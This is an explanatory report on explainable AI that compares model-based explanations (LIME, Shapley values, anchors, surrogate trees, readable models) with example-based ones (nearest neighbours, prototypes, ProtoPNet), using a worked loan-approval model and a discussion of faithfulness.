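# Model-based and example-based explanations of AI systems

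## Describing the model or showing cases

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that tries to give people an understandable account of what an AI system does and why. Most of the systems it studies are trained models, which are mathematical functions that turn an input into an output. Developers collect past cases, called training data, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until the outputs fit those cases well. A feature is a measurable property of an input, such as a person's income, a word in a sentence or a pixel in an image. The output may be a probability, a category or, for a language model, a stretch of text.

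There are two broad ways to explain an AI model. A model-based explanation describes the function the model computes, or its internal workings, through weights, feature contributions, rules or mechanisms. An example-based explanation shows particular cases, real or constructed, and leaves the reader to generalise from them.

### One refused loan

Take a lender with a very small model. It has two features, income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars, and its output is the log-odds of approval:

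log-odds of approval = 0.1 × income − 0.25 × debt − 0.2

Log-odds express a probability on a stretched scale. Zero means an even chance, and a negative number means refusal is more likely than approval. The lender approves anyone above zero. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 20 gets 3 − 5 − 0.2 = −2.2, a probability of about 0.10, so the lender turns her down.

She would learn from a model-based explanation that only income and debt matter, that a given amount of debt hurts her more than the same amount of income helps, and that her debt outweighed her income.

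An example-based explanation could show her the outcomes of past applications from people with similar finances, or a typical approved applicant, who carries little debt. It could describe an imaginary applicant with her income and half her debt, whom the lender would have approved. It could also identify the past loans that most influenced the model's weights.

Someone who has the model's weights can work out its output for any applicant, including ones she has not been shown. If she has only example cases, she has to guess the rule that connects them, which is fairly easy with two features and much harder with two hundred.

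The argument for cases is that people are used to them. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, point to psychological research on how people use examples in everyday life to understand things and make arguments. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) makes the same point about pathologists, who already compare ambiguous slides with familiar reference cases. But a reader can find a case natural and still draw the wrong lesson from it. Poché and colleagues give the example of two red, round objects, where the person assumes that the colour made them similar while the model relies on the shape. If the refused applicants in the lender's letter all happen to rent their homes, our applicant may well conclude that she was refused because she rents, even though the model has no feature for renting.

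### Reasoning, capability and origin

People who ask for an explanation may want to know about the model's reasoning (why it gave this output), its capability (where it succeeds and fails), or the origin of its behavior (where it learned to behave this way).

For the loan model, the formula completely answers the question about reasoning, but not the questions about capability or origin. Somebody would have to compare the model's outputs with what happened to real borrowers to learn whether the people it approves repay their loans, or whether it does badly with the self-employed. The numbers 0.1 and −0.25 don't contain that information. They also don't explain why debt has such a heavy weight. Somebody would need the training data to tell whether the weight comes from loans made just before a recession, when unusually many indebted borrowers defaulted.

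Ordinary users do ask about a system's capability. In *Invisible Users*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023) asked 32 laypeople to choose, rank and comment on kinds of explanation for tasks such as buying a house and checking their risk of diabetes. To decide how far to trust the system, participants wanted to know how well it performed and which features mattered. The researchers had to supply performance figures separately, as context, because no feature, example or rule contained them. Cases can help users judge capability if someone picks them for that purpose. Participants who saw typical examples also wanted atypical ones, to check the edge cases for safety and bias.

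The origin question explains some of the confusion in the literature. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), example-based explanation means finding the training examples that influenced an output. *Example-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes example-based methods as a way to link training data to a model's behaviour. An imaginary applicant with half the debt bears on the reasoning question and has nothing to do with training data. Two studies of "example-based explanation" may therefore be about different things.

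### How much of the model an explanation covers

A local explanation concerns one output, such as the sum that produced −2.2 for our applicant. A global explanation, such as the loan formula, concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. Cases can also be local or global. The imaginary applicant with half the debt is local because it starts from our applicant's application, while a set of typical approved applicants gives a global picture. The difference hardly matters for a model that people can read, since the same formula serves for one applicant or for all of them, but it matters more as models grow. Speith (2022) observes in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* that a very large decision tree may be impossible to grasp as a whole, although a patient reader could still trace a single decision through it.

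The loan model is simple enough to read, so the lender can use the model itself as the explanation, and the explanation cannot differ from the model. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) describes a medical example. Researchers built a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, and it treated asthma as lowering the risk. Because the model was readable, they could recognise the error and correct it.

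A neural network can have millions of weights, and publishing them all would not help the public understand the model. Developers therefore add a "post hoc" explanation afterwards, for instance by fitting a simple surrogate model that imitates the complex one. The added explanation is easier to read, but it can be wrong about the model.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, give a reason not to always build readable models, which is that simple models sometimes predict worse on complex data. Speith notes that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes this and holds that readable models could handle most problems given enough time and expertise. Even then, somebody has to check that the model is readable, because a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

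This distinction is independent of the one between describing a model and showing cases. For example, the k-nearest-neighbours method finds the k past applicants most similar to a new one and uses their outcomes to predict the new one's. The model is readable, and the obvious way to explain its output is to show those past applicants.

### Faithfulness

Suppose the lender's letter had said the decision was based on the applicant's short time at her current address. She would probably have believed this, but it would have been false, since the model has no feature for addresses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning that led to the model's output. They suggest that being plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination, and imagine a judge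 who relies on a convincing but wrong account of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) raises the same worry about language models, whose fluent explanations can miss the computations that shaped the answer.

Showing that an explanation helps people do better also does not establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had no connection with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also urge researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for the job. An explanation simpler than the model must lose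 something, so it will always fail to match the model on some inputs.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes measuring an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps an observer predict the model's outputs on related inputs. Other researchers delete the features cited in an explanation and check whether the output changes, or keep only those features and check whether it stays the same. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

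Their best illustration is a credit model, larger than ours, that scores the risk of default. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 by themselves, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The refusal notice has room for two reasons. A method that splits joint effects equally assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so the notice lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the credit-use figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

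The notice also cannot rely on naming the factor that would help most if changed alone. When a penalty applies if *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one changes nothing, so a test of single changes would credit neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" leaves such choices open, and that whoever picks a measure has to justify it by the explanation's purpose. That seems right, so when a report says only that a method "is faithful", readers should ask which measure the researchers used.

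Faithfulness is harder to assess when the explanation consists of cases. Markus and colleagues split it into completeness (the explanation contains enough to compute the output) and soundness (what it contains is true of the model), and in 2020 they found no way to measure either for example-based explanations. Imaginary cases are easy to check, since anyone with access to the loan model can enter the applicant with half the debt and confirm that she passes. Similar past cases are harder to check because somebody must first decide what "similar" means. If the lender compares raw incomes and debts, Poché and colleagues would object that the result reflects the data more than the model's workings. Checking the cases also cannot guarantee that the reader will generalise from them correctly.

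### Unsettled names

Researchers do not agree on names for these types of explanation. Studies usually contrast example-based explanations with "feature-based" or "rule-based" ones. Jin and colleagues use all three names, while Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) prefer "function-based", "feature attribution" and "example-based" in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*. In this report, "model-based" covers every explanation that describes the function the model computes, including feature attributions and rules.

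This report uses "model-based" more broadly than most authors do. Murdoch and colleagues use the term for building models that are readable by construction, as opposed to analysing a model afterwards, and *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) still follows them. Their definition excludes feature attributions for a neural network, which this report counts as model-based. Markus and colleagues fall in between, counting surrogate models as model-based but putting attributions in a separate class.

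"Example-based" is used more consistently, although *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists "record-based", "instance-based" and "case-based" as synonyms. Its boundaries are still unclear. Anchors, for instance, are rules stating which feature values are enough to keep an output unchanged. Jin and colleagues sensibly group them with rules, whereas *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) groups them with examples.

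Counterfactuals are the hardest explanations to classify. A counterfactual is an altered version of an input for which the model gives a different output, like the applicant with half the debt. Speith compared eleven papers that sort explanation methods and found counterfactuals under "local explanation" in one and "example-based explanation" in another. Molnar's textbook on the subject lists them with other local methods, such as Shapley values, a form of feature attribution. These classifications are compatible, because "local" describes how much of the model an explanation covers and "example-based" describes what the reader sees.

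*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives a better reason for classing counterfactuals elsewhere. It groups counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that US lenders must give for a refusal, and calls both "feature-highlighting explanations" because each picks out a few features and withholds the rest. A principal reason might read "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and a counterfactual might tell the applicant that another $5,000 of income would have got her the loan, but neither shows her a case.

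Counterfactuals nonetheless count as examples here, because the method finds a complete input, and the sentence about $5,000 summarises how that input differs from hers. The input can even describe a real person. Poché and colleagues look for counterfactuals in the training data, where the nearest past applicant with the opposite outcome can serve as one. *EUCA* (2021) defines all its examples by how they compare with the reader's own case, and a counterfactual is the one with similar features and a different output. The applicant also still has to generalise, since learning that half the debt would have been enough does not tell her what a higher income would have done. However, a lender who reports only the difference between two cases has given her something very close to a feature-based explanation. A study in which counterfactuals do well is therefore weaker evidence for showing people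 cases than one in which similar past applicants do well.

### Who needs to know what

A loan officer who sees the model's score before deciding mainly needs to know when to overrule it. That depends mostly on the model's capability, meaning how often it errs and for which sorts of applicant. The reasons for a score also matter, especially when the score looks wrong. Jin and colleagues found that users who disagreed with a system wanted explanations so they could verify its decision, while users who agreed with it might not need any.

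The applicant wants to know why she was refused and what she can do about it. Subhash and colleagues observe that a list of things to change should be fairly short and contain no false positives, so that acting on it does change the output. This is harder than it looks because, as Barocas and colleagues point out, features do not correspond directly to actions. If a model also counts length of employment, an applicant who takes a better-paid job to raise her income resets her length of employment to zero and may be refused again. They add that advice about the nearest route to approval can omit the factors that weighed most heavily against her, which she may need to know to contest the decision.

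Speith writes that an individual may want to know whether she has suffered discrimination, while a regulator presumably aims to curb discrimination at large. A faithful letter explaining one refusal cannot show whether the lender treats whole groups differently. For that, a regulator needs global explanations, error rates broken down by group, and a way to check that the letters give the real reasons. According to a Bank for International Settlements paper quoted in GRIP's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*, financial supervisors already expect firms to be able to explain their AI models and are unlikely to trust results that nobody can understand. The article also notes that existing rules on model risk cover explainability only at a very high level.

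## How model-based explanations are computed

A lender with a readable model can use the model itself as the explanation. For other models, most well-known methods work by feeding the model altered inputs and recording how its output changes.

### Models that people can read

In a linear model such as the loan formula, every feature has one weight, which is how our applicant's income came to contribute 3 and her debt −5. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve and adds up the results:

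log-odds of approval = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(debt)

The curve for debt could stay flat up to 10 and then fall steeply, which a single weight cannot represent. People can still read the model one feature at a time, because the curve for debt is the same at every income. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features, so debt can count more when income is low.

Small decision trees and rule lists consist of if-then statements. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes fitting one by searching for the list that minimises

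share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worthwhile only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because there are many possible lists, but the CORELS algorithm completed it in under a minute on data about reoffending in Broward County, Florida. The resulting list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

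US courts use a proprietary risk score called COMPAS in decisions on bail and parole. It uses more than 130 factors, yet on the Broward County data its rates of false positives and false negatives were similar to those of the three rules. Rudin uses this comparison to argue that high-stakes decisions should rest on readable models rather than "black boxes", meaning models too complicated or too secret for anyone to understand. Neither the three rules nor COMPAS considers the seriousness of the current charge. A judge who reads the rules can see this omission and allow for it, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that COMPAS shares it. The length of the COMPAS questionnaire also makes errors likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of the questionnaires will contain at least one error.

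Rudin does not think an explanation added afterwards solves the problem. Suppose a simple explanation agrees with the black box for 90% of defendants. A defendant cannot tell whether he is among the other 10%, so he has little reason to trust the explanation or the model behind it.

One reply is that some tasks need models too complex to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, point out that almost no readable rule-based system suits text or images, because these have so many features. In *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to prefer readable models for social and demographic data, but accepts that the most effective systems for classifying images or recognising speech are likely to be opaque. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major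 gains in computer vision, but thinks developers can build some readability into those models too.

Rudin says that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on data in tables, such as loan records. When she worked to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading the models to find and correct faults in the data.

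Later evidence is mixed. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. A type of additive model and a method that searches for formulas did best at predicting numbers. No method was reliably ahead at sorting cases into two classes, as a lender does, so a lender who finds one readable model inaccurate should try others. Billa and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of additive models as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models stay competitive on small tables but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many features.

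The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) is less favorable to readable models. It rates models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess, and its best linear entry scored 919, compared with 1569 for a leading neural network. With a gap that large, the higher-rated model should win about 98% of head-to-head comparisons. However, linear models are the least flexible of the readable ones, and Elo ratings don't measure how much a model wins by. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the benchmark's top ten consisted entirely of tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, and automated systems that tune and combine models. Neither type is readable in the way the loan formula is.

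Rudin claims only that a trade-off between readability and accuracy is not inevitable, and these rankings do not refute that. But they suggest that a lender who insists on a readable model should expect to lose some accuracy, and should measure the loss before deciding whether it matters. In the COMPAS comparison, the readable model was no less accurate.

Additive models can become too complicated to read, just as deep decision trees can. Koike (*BAM*, 2026) observes that additive models with pair terms often learn surfaces so irregular that practitioners cannot check them against what they know about the subject. Koike restricted each pair term to a simple bell-shaped surface and, on six datasets, matched the accuracy of standard additive models without pair terms.

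### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), which fits a simple surrogate to a model's behaviour near one input. To explain how a model classifies a text, LIME makes several thousand copies of the text with words deleted at random and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from the words present, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The explanation consists of the words in the formula and their weights, and the user sets a limit on how many words the formula may contain. For an image, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

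If f is the model, g the linear formula and z an altered copy of the input x, the fit minimises

sum over all copies of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

where the closeness weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows. The number σ sets how wide a neighbourhood counts as "near".

For the loan model, the software would vary income and debt. Close to our applicant, the probability of approval rises by about 0.9 percentage points for each extra thousand of income and falls by about 2.2 points for each extra thousand of debt, so a narrow LIME fit would give roughly those weights. The weights are inaccurate for larger changes. According to them, halving her debt would raise her probability of approval from 10% to 32%, and she would still be refused. The model would actually output 57%, and the lender would approve her. Whoever runs LIME has to choose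 the width of the neighbourhood, and a wider one would produce larger weights because it would include applicants for whom the probability changes faster.

LIME needs to run the model on chosen inputs but doesn't need access to its weights, so an outside auditor could use LIME on a lender's system. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to compute an explanation for a forest of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a large image classifier.

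Ribeiro and colleagues show how useful this can be with a model that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The model classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. LIME identified which words mattered, but the researchers had to examine the training data to learn why.

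The method also depends on how the software divides the input into parts. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of patches can explain that output, because the tone covers the whole picture. If the model's behaviour is highly non-linear even near the input, no linear formula will fit. In *Anchors*, the same researchers show a sentence in which LIME gives the word "not" a positive influence on a sentiment score, because the phrase is "not bad". A reader who assumed that "not" had the same influence in another sentence would be wrong, and the explanation does not indicate where it stops applying.

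Random sampling adds another source of error. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to it, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting the surrogate.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint cost or payoff among the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies it to models under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP treats the features as players and divides among them the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for some point of comparison.

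The simplest version compares the applicant with one reference applicant. The software starts from the reference, switches the features one at a time to the applicant's values, and notes how much the output changes at each step. The size of each change usually depends on which features have already switched, so the software repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. In symbols, for a model with d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

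φᵢ = sum over all sets S of other features: [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's values, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

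Suppose the reference applicant has an income of 50 and debts of 15, which gives an approval probability of 0.741. Changing only the income to our applicant's 30 lowers the probability to 0.279. Changing only the debts to her 20 lowers it from 0.741 to 0.450, and changing both gives her own probability of 0.100. The two features can be changed in two orders.

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
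|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.279 − 0.741 = −0.462 | 0.100 − 0.279 = −0.179 |
| Debt first | 0.100 − 0.450 = −0.350 | 0.450 − 0.741 = −0.291 |
| Average | −0.406 | −0.235 |

The two averages add up to −0.641, the whole difference between 0.741 and 0.100. By this calculation, her income was the main reason for the refusal.

She can also be compared with someone who earns 35 and owes 5, whose probability of approval is 0.886. Changing only that person's income to hers gives 0.825, and changing only the debt gives 0.154. The Shapley values are −0.058 for income and −0.728 for debt, so debt now accounts for almost the whole difference, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed.

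Both calculations are correct. The first explains why she was less likely to get a loan than a person with a much higher income and slightly less debt, and the second compares her with a person who earns about the same and owes far less. The contributions of 3 and −5 in the loan formula amount to a third comparison, with someone who has no income and no debt, in which her income counts in her favour. A lender who has to name one main reason could therefore influence which reason that is by choosing the reference. An applicant who receives Shapley values should also learn whom the lender compared her with.

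There is no standard reference. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls the choice difficult and lists an input of all zeros and the average input as common options. If the reference is the average input, any feature on which the applicant is average gets a value of zero, even if the model relies on it heavily. Many tools instead average over a large number of reference cases from the data. The values then no longer depend on one person, but they still depend on the group, so comparing the applicant with all past applicants can give different numbers from comparing her with approved ones.

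Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, identify a deeper disagreement about what leaving a feature out means. The calculation above replaces the feature's value with the reference's value. Lundberg and Lee instead define SHAP using the average output over cases that share the known features, although in practice they often simplify this by treating the features as independent. Under this conditional method, a feature that the model never uses can receive some of the credit. If renters tend to have low incomes, learning that an applicant rents lowers the expected probability of approval, so renting gets part of the blame even though the loan model has no such feature. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten features. The conditional method gave non-zero values to the seven unused features, while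 the method with a fixed reference correctly gave them zero. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude from such values that a model uses a forbidden feature.

Filling gaps from a reference can create people who could not exist, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years in the same job, and the model's outputs for them may mean little. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ only in how they fill the gaps, and no version was best on every measure. The fixed reference seems the better choice for someone who wants to know what the model does with its inputs, because it cannot attribute any of the output to a feature that the model does not use.

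The values also depend on which output the software divides among the features, as Kumar and Chandran (2021) show in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*. With the first reference applicant, income and debt contribute −2 and −1.25 to our applicant's log-odds. If the output is instead the decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, income and debt each contribute −0.5, because either change alone turns approval into refusal.

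Lundberg and Lee proved that, given these choices, only one set of additive contributions has certain desirable properties. Computing it exactly requires going through every combination of features, and 20 features have over a million combinations. Their Kernel SHAP method therefore samples combinations and fits a weighted linear formula to the results. This is much like LIME, except that Lundberg and Lee derived the closeness weights from the Shapley formula. Kernel SHAP requires only some reference data and the ability to run the model.

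A Shapley value accounts for a difference that has already occurred. The applicant can't tell from the −0.406 for income how much more she would have to earn to get the loan. Neither the Shapley values nor the loan formula explains why debt has such a heavy weight.

### Gradients and heatmaps

Developers with full access to a neural network can calculate its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly. For our applicant, the gradient is 0.9 and −2.2 percentage points, the same values that a narrow LIME fit would estimate from samples. For an image classifier, software can colour each pixel by the size of its gradient to make a heatmap, or saliency map.

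A method called integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. Sundararajan and Najmi give the formula for feature i as

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line from x′ to x

where x is the applicant and x′ the reference. With the first reference applicant, income gets −0.394 and debt −0.247. These have the same total as the Shapley values but divide it slightly differently, and they depend on the reference in the same way. The method does not work for forests of decision trees, whose outputs move in jumps and so have no useful gradient.

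A heatmap shows which pixels matter but not what the network does with them. Rudin presents two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical. Anybody who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing.

### Rules and imitation trees

As long as an input meets the conditions of an anchor, changing its other features almost never changes the output. For our applicant, "income at most 30 and debt at least 12" is an anchor, because the loan model refuses everyone who meets both conditions. "Debt at least 20" is less reliable, since the model approves a person who owes 20 and earns more than 52. It could still count as an anchor if such people were rare among the cases tested.

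Ribeiro and colleagues define a rule's precision as how often the model's output stays the same when the input is altered but still meets the rule, and they require at least 95%. Coverage is the share of all altered inputs that meet the rule. *MAnchors* (2025) describes the aim as finding the rule with the widest coverage among those that are very likely to be precise enough. Checking every rule would take too long, so the software starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, choosing the one that raises the estimated precision most. When two candidates are close, it runs the model on more samples. Like LIME, it only needs to be able to run the model.

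For a model that predicted which loans would go bad, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a credit score of 649 or below was enough by itself for the model to predict "bad loan". For scores in the middle range, the rule also had to include the size of the loan. Another system, which answered questions about pictures, said "dog" when asked which animal was shown in one picture. The anchor was the word "What", and the system also answered "dog" when asked "What floor is featured in this picture?"

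The reader knows exactly when an anchor applies, but she can't tell from LIME's weights when they apply. However, an anchor gives no information about cases that don't meet its conditions. Our applicant might infer that reducing her debt to 11 would get her a loan. At an income of 30 it would, but someone who earns 20 and owes 11 doesn't meet the anchor's conditions and is still refused. Inputs near the boundary between two outputs may also need long rules that cover few other cases.

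Researchers can describe a whole model by training a small decision tree to imitate it. Craven and Shavlik did this for neural networks in the 1990s, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, with an algorithm called TREPAN. It labels the training cases with the network's outputs rather than their true labels, then grows a tree to reproduce them. An ordinary tree runs short of data in its lower branches, but TREPAN can generate new cases and run the network on them, and it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each split. With at most 15 splits, the trees agreed with the networks on 86% to 96% of test cases in four subject areas. They were also more accurate than trees trained directly on the data, though less accurate than the networks.

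Such trees can change from one run to the next. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) repeatedly extracted trees from the same model of diabetes risk. Two trees shared on average 52% of their splits when each estimate used 2,000 samples, and 67% when it used 20,000. Trees from an earlier method shared only 25% even with 20,000 samples. Two auditors could therefore examine the same model and get noticeably different explanations of it.

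A tree can also match a model's outputs without reaching them the way the model does. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement on outputs external fidelity and agreement on how the model reaches them internal fidelity, and notes that the first does not guarantee the second. Rudin's example is an analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, whose journalists fitted a linear surrogate that included race and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that a surrogate can predict the scores from race even if COMPAS never uses it, because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data.

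A surrogate's average rate of agreement with the model can hide large differences between groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports gaps of up to 13.5% in how accurately global surrogates matched a model for different subgroups. Gaps remained when the model's training data contained equal numbers from each subgroup. A regulator who uses a surrogate to look for discrimination should therefore ask for its agreement rate in each group.

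## How example-based explanations are computed

To explain a model by example, software picks a few cases out of thousands or constructs a new one. Some rules for picking cases don't use the model, so the cases they produce describe only the data.

### Nearest neighbours

The simplest approach is to show the past cases closest to the input, which requires a measure of distance. A lender could use straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in income and debt.

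Suppose the lender's records contain two past applicants. Ana earned 30 and owed 10, while Ben earned 45 and owed 20. Our applicant earns 30 and owes 20. Her distance is 10 from Ana and 15 from Ben, so the lender would show her Ana. But the loan model approves Ana, whose log-odds are 0.3, so resembling Ana does not explain why our applicant was refused.

A thousand dollars of debt changes the model's output 2.5 times as much as a thousand dollars of income, but the distance counts them equally. If the lender multiplies each difference by the model's weight for that feature, Ana is at a distance of 2.5 and Ben at 1.5. Ben, whom the model also refuses, then becomes the nearest neighbour.

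A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list of numbers. That list is the network's internal representation of the input, or embedding. Because the network has no single weight for each feature, software can measure distances between embeddings instead of raw features. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*, which describes a commercial tool that does this, says developers often choose the second-to-last layer. It recommends trying several layers and keeping one whose examples match the input's class or look sensible. Choosing a layer because its examples look sensible is risky, since they may be plausible without being faithful.

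*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) multiplies each number in the layer by the weight connecting it to the predicted class, much as the lender did with income and debt. This tends to find neighbours that the network puts in the same class for similar reasons. *NObSP* (2026) likewise ranks training cases by how closely their feature contributions match those of the input.

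In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) tested whether such similarity measures depend on the model. They ranked the training cases by similarity to an input twice, first using a trained network and then using one with random weights. If the two rankings agree, the measure does not depend on what the network learned. Distances between raw inputs fail this test because they don't use the network. Euclidean distance passed when the researchers computed it on the last hidden layer but failed when they computed it on all the hidden layers together, so neighbours found using a model's internals do not necessarily reflect what it learned.

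The best measure in these tests compared gradients. For each case, it computes the direction in which further training on that case would change the model's weights, and it treats two cases as similar if those directions match. With this measure, the most similar training case belonged to the network's predicted class 99.6% of the time on average, compared with 89% when the same type of comparison was applied to the last hidden layer and 67% when it was applied to raw inputs.

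Neighbours can help a developer work out why a model made a mistake. Google Cloud gives the example of a classifier that confidently labels a bird as a plane. If the nearest training images are all dark silhouettes of planes, the developer probably needs more silhouettes of birds. If the nearest images are mostly birds, the data were adequate and the model failed to learn from them, so a more complex model might help.

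A reader who sees several neighbours also has to combine them. One simple way is to average their outcomes, giving closer neighbours more weight. *Comparables XAI* (2026) also adjusts each neighbour for its differences from the input.

Anyone who has the past cases can find neighbours by comparing raw features. Finding neighbours that reflect how the model processes cases usually requires its embeddings or gradients, so an outside auditor would need the developer's cooperation. A lender that uses such explanations also has to be willing to show one customer another customer's finances.

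### Prototypes and criticisms

A nearest neighbour helps explain one output. To give a global picture, software can select prototypes, a small set of typical cases. *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) argues that people over-generalise from typical cases, and therefore adds "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly.

Their method, MMD-critic, looks for prototypes whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the whole dataset. It measures the gap with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If x stands for a case in the data and z for a prototype, the software minimises

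MMD² = average of k(z, z′) − 2 × average of k(z, x) + average of k(x, x′)

where each average runs over all pairs of the kind shown. The function k, called a kernel, scores the similarity of two cases. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−γ × distance²), which equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The middle term rewards prototypes that are close to many cases. The first term penalises prototypes that are close to each other, and the last doesn't depend on the prototypes at all.

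If four past applicants have debts of 4, 5, 6 and 20, and γ is 0.5, then using the applicant who owes 5 as the only prototype gives an MMD² of 0.31. Using the applicant who owes 4 or the one who owes 6 gives 0.55, and using the one who owes 20 gives 0.92. The software picks the applicant who owes 5 because that gives the lowest MMD². With larger datasets it can't try every possible set of prototypes, so it adds them one at a time, always choosing the case that lowers MMD² most.

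To find criticisms, the software computes the "witness function" for each remaining case x:

witness(x) = average of k(x, data) − average of k(x, prototypes)

A witness function value far from zero means that the prototypes misrepresent how common cases like x are. In the example, the value is 0.25 for the applicant who owes 20 and −0.17 for those who owe 4 and 6, so the applicant who owes 20 becomes the criticism. When the software selects several criticisms, it also favours ones that differ from each other.

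The line between prototypes and criticisms depends on how many prototypes the user requests. If the lender had asked for two, the applicant who owes 20 would have been the second prototype. The label "criticism" doesn't mean that something is wrong with a case.

This calculation does not use the loan model. Kim and colleagues list kernels that depend on a model as future work. To explain the model with their method, the lender would show the model's output for each prototype and criticism, which requires only the data and the ability to run the model. The reader would then learn how the model treats ordinary and unusual applicants, but not which cases it treats as alike.

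### Networks that classify by comparison

Developers can also build prototypes into the model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced a network called ProtoPNet, which identifies bird species by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. It classifies an image in three steps:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each with its own embedding.
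2. The network compares every patch with every prototype and keeps the best match for each prototype. If d is the distance between a patch and a prototype, their similarity is log[(d² + 1)/(d² + ε)], where ε is a small constant. This is large for a close match and near zero for a poor one.
3. The network multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to give a score for each species.

One photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow had a similarity score of 3.954 with a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 with a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. The user can see both prototypes, the matching region of the photograph and the scores.

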